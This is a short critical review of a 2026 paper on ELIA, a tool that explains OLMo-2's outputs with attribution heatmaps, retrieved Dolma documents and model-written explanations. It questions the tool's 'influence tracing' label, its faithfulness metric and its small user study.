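Most developers can't retrain a large model to make it easier to explain. ELIA, a web application presented in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), explains OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, without changing it. For each prompt, it shows a heatmap of how much each prompt token contributed to each token of the answer, calculated by gradients, integrated gradients or token removal. The same page lists similar documents from Dolma, a large collection of training text for the OLMo models.

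ELIA calls its document search "influence tracing", but it is a nearest-neighbour search that starts from the prompt and doesn't use the answer. If the model answered the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, the user would see the same documents both times. The documents could be useful background, but they can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other. Steerling-8B at least starts its search from what the model wrote.

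A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, turns the heatmap into a written explanation, and a program checks the explanation's claims against the underlying data. Eidt and Feldhus report that between 87% and 92% of claims about attribution passed. They call this faithfulness, but it measures only how well the text matches the heatmap. If the heatmap misrepresents OLMo-2, an accurate description of the heatmap will too.

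According to the written explanation in one example about the capital of France, the word "The" had an average score of 0.16 and mattered because it set a formal tone. The program marked this claim as verified because 0.16 was above its threshold of 0.08. The score is correct, but it doesn't support the part about tone, which a reader would take as the reason the word mattered.

Many people seem to find the heatmap hard to use, and the written explanations are meant to help them. Eidt and Feldhus had 18 computer science students try the application. The heatmap's median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study, and students preferred displays they could explore. Novices still answered 95% of the multiple-choice questions about the displays correctly, and experts answered 100%. These scores are so close to the maximum that it is hard to tell whether the heatmap, the written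 explanation or the questions themselves made the answers easy to find.
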